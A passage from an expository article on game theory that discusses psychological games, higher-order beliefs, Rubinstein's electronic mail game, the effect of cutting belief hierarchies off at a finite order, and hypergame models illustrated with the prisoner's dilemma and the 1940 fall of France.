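When f = 1 and f′ = 0, x brings Ann flowers while believing she is certain she will get nothing. This can't happen in a psychological equilibrium, because every player there is certain of the others' strategies. These beliefs also can't come from a common prior. Here x is certain of meeting a type of Ann who is certain of meeting x′, and a prior consistent with both beliefs would give probability zero to every combination of types.

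Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that a strategy profile is a psychological equilibrium if and only if having every type of each player follow it is an equilibrium of the translated game. If both types of Bob intend the same thing, it makes no difference which one Ann thinks he is. So when every type follows the profile, everyone's beliefs match it, and the test for deviations is the same as in the original game. A model with a single type for each player is therefore enough to find all the psychological equilibria.

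Adding types can create new equilibria even with a common prior. If Ann has only one type and thinks the other player is equally likely to be type x or type x′, then x can bring flowers for certain while x′ brings nothing. Ann then expects flowers with probability 1/2, although neither x nor x′ randomises.

The choice of types can also determine whether an equilibrium exists. An ordinary Bayesian game with finitely many types and actions always has one if players may randomize over their actions. But suppose Bob prefers to bring nothing if Ann is completely certain of getting flowers, and prefers to bring flowers otherwise. Bjorndahl and colleagues show with an equivalent example that there is no equilibrium if Ann knows Bob's type. If each of Bob's types thinks Ann believes he is the other type, then x bringing flowers and x′ bringing nothing is an equilibrium.

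### What the translation leaves in place

After the translation, Ann is still uncertain about Bob's strategy, which the equilibrium determines, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian game she would be uncertain about a fact fixed before play. A solver therefore needs β to write down the payoffs it will use to test β. With one type per player, the problem is the original psychological game again.

Giving Ann's expectation a prior, as in the trust game, would avoid this circularity, but her expectation could then be wrong. Suppose her expectation is 0.1 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 with probability 1/4. Bob's average estimate of it is 0.3, so flowers are worth 0.4 to him and he always brings them. This is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, although both types of Ann are wrong about what he will do.

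Belief hierarchies can have the same mathematical form in both kinds of game. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) builds a universal type space whose lowest level consists of the opponent's strategies instead of facts, but the steps above that level are the same.

Rewriting a Bayesian game as a psychological game is easier than the reverse. Nature draws the types, the players act, and the payoff formulas don't use beliefs about strategies. This requires a theory that allows a chance move followed by choices that depend on it, as the dynamic theory of Battigalli and Dufwenberg does. Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore describe their games as more general than static psychological games and less general than dynamic ones. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, cautions that an actual chance draw and ignorance about the other players are different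 situations, even though the same mathematics can represent both.

### A finite chain of messages

*Data as Commodity* calls the universal type space "useless for computation", because even its second level consists of probability distributions over a continuum. A program has to use a short list of types or ignore beliefs above some order. The prototype by Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoids this choice by considering only equilibria, in which the strategies determine all the beliefs. A modeller can also replace exact probabilities with a few discrete beliefs. *Language-based Games* (2013), by Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, allows this by defining payoffs over statements in a chosen language, such as "Alice believes that Bob will propose".

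Cutting a hierarchy off at a finite order can change the solution completely. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed this with two players who have to coordinate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a numerical example. Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. Both should choose A in state 1, which has probability 0.51, and B in state 2. Each gets 2 if they coordinate on the right action. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A gets −4, and choosing A in state 2 yields 0.

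Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 2, her computer sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. If each message has a 1% chance of going missing, the two computers send a total of 100 messages on average.

In state 1, Lizzi chooses A. If Joanna has received nothing, she gives state 1 a probability of 99%. A is worth 1.98 to her and B at most −3.94, so she chooses A too.

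Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message went missing, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing. The first is slightly more likely (probability 1/1.99, or about 50.3%), and in that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B therefore gives Lizzi an expected payoff of at most −1.02, so she chooses A, which gives her 0. The same reasoning applies to Joanna after her first confirmation, to Lizzi after her second message, and so on, so both choose A however many messages arrive.

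After 50 messages from each computer, both players know that it is state 2, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still get 0 each. If state 2 were common knowledge, both choosing B and getting 2 each would be an equilibrium. A program that treated 50 levels of knowledge as common knowledge would accept this equilibrium. The argument against Lizzi choosing B after 50 messages has 101 steps, so the program would stop before finding it.

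More levels of knowledge don't always make coordination easier. If Joanna's computer never replied, there would be an equilibrium in which Lizzi chose B in state 2, expecting 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94, and Joanna chose B whenever the message arrived. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a version in which a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can then coordinate on the riskier action if messages seldom fail. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message, and each message is lost independently with probability ε. With the payoffs above, a player who receives hers does better with B if 2(1 − ε) > 4ε, or ε < 1/3.

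### When a cut is harmless

Higher-order beliefs matter less when players respond only weakly to one another. Weinstein and Yildiz use the example of two firms that choose quantities q₁ and q₂ of a product. The price is θ − q₁ − q₂, production costs nothing, and the firms are unsure of the demand θ. Each firm's best quantity is half its estimate of θ minus half the quantity it expects from its rival. The rival's quantity follows the same rule, so substituting repeatedly gives

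q₁ = E₁[θ]/2 − E₁E₂[θ]/4 + E₁E₂E₁[θ]/8 − …,

where E₁ is firm 1's expectation and E₁E₂[θ] is what firm 1 expects firm 2's estimate to be. Each order counts half as much as the one before. If quantities lie between 0 and 1, the first ten orders determine firm 1's quantity to within 1/1,024.

In another of their games, each player wants to match θ plus b times the other's action. Suppose both players' signals are fairly accurate, and a player with a signal of 1 has a first-order expectation of 0.9, a second-order expectation of 0.9², and so on. The table shows the action calculated from a limited number of orders of expectation.

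| Strength of response b | First order only | First three orders | First ten orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 1.05 | 0.90 | 2.55 | 7.07 | 16.36 |

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a player's beliefs above order k can safely be ignored if a change in her beliefs about others' actions always changes her best response by at most b times as much, for some b below 1. The effect of all the ignored beliefs is then at most a constant times bᵏ. When b is instead 1.05, ten orders of beliefs give less than half of the equilibrium action.

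The e-mail game fails this condition because a small change in beliefs can make a player switch from A to B. In state 2, B becomes the better choice when the probability that the other player chooses B exceeds 2/3. Games with finitely many actions, the usual input for model checkers, generally have such jumps. Ignoring beliefs above order k is still harmless in these games if repeatedly eliminating actions that cannot be best responses leaves one action after k rounds. But Weinstein and Yildiz report that higher-order beliefs must matter a great deal if two or more actions survive the elimination of those that are never strictly best.

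*Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* (Penta, 2012) describes a related result by Weinstein and Yildiz (2007). If players have no information about payoffs, only very weak predictions about a one-shot game survive small changes in higher-order beliefs. Penta considers the no-information assumption unnatural in many settings, and extends the analysis to players with some information and to games with several stages.

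In a psychological game, a program may be able to drop higher-order beliefs from the payoff formula without error, but not from the players' reasoning. Bob's guilt in the trust game depends only on his second-order belief, so dropping third-order beliefs doesn't change his payoff. Predicting whether Ann will trust him may still require higher-order beliefs.

### Players who are wrong about the game

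If a common prior gives the true state a positive probability, no player can ever rule that state out. Peter Bennett's hypergames, introduced in 1977, allow players to be wrong about which game they are in. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) distinguishes three levels. At level 0, everyone knows the true game. At level 1, players have their own versions of the game and assume that the others see it as they do. At level 2, they also have beliefs about the others' versions.

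To explain observed play, Trencsenyi's program generates possible versions of the game for each player and keeps those in which the observed actions are part of an equilibrium. It uses answer-set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the user states facts and constraints and a solver lists every combination that satisfies them.

One test case is mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The user allows four attitudes (selfish, altruistic, hostile and cooperative), each of which ranks the four outcomes differently. The program finds four versions of the game in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In each, the player is either altruistic or cooperative and expects the other player to be altruistic or cooperative too. Since each of the two players can have any of the four versions, a single observation has 16 explanations at level 2.

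The other test case is the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed in 1979. The table gives the Germans' payoffs, and the French get 5 minus the number shown.

| | French reinforce the Maginot Line | French reinforce the north | French counter-attack in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germans attack the Maginot Line** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Germans attack the north** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
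| **Germans attack through the Ardennes** | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The French did not consider the Ardennes. In the game they saw, attacking the north was always better for the Germans, so reinforcing the north was a rational reply. The program finds only one explanation for the German attack, which is that the Germans were certain the French would reinforce the north. This agrees with Bennett and Dando's suggestion that the Germans had intelligence about the French plan.

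The explanation is unique only because the program ignores mixed strategies. Suppose the Germans thought the French might reinforce either the Maginot Line or the north. If the numbers are payoffs, that game has an equilibrium in which the Germans attack through the Ardennes with probability 1/3, so the attack could have happened without any military intelligence. Trencsenyi treats the numbers as rankings, which can't be averaged, so the program could not find this equilibrium.

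A modeller could rewrite this hypergame as a Bayesian game without a common prior. Harsanyi argued that a missing action can be represented as an available action with a very low payoff. The French would then be a type that is certain an Ardennes attack is worth −100 to the Germans. Because they are certain, they would need some way other than Bayes' rule to revise this belief when the tanks arrived.

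Trencsenyi's program so far covers only one-shot games between two players. More observations could rule out some of its explanations. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an altruistic player would cooperate even with someone known to defect, while a cooperative player would defect in return.
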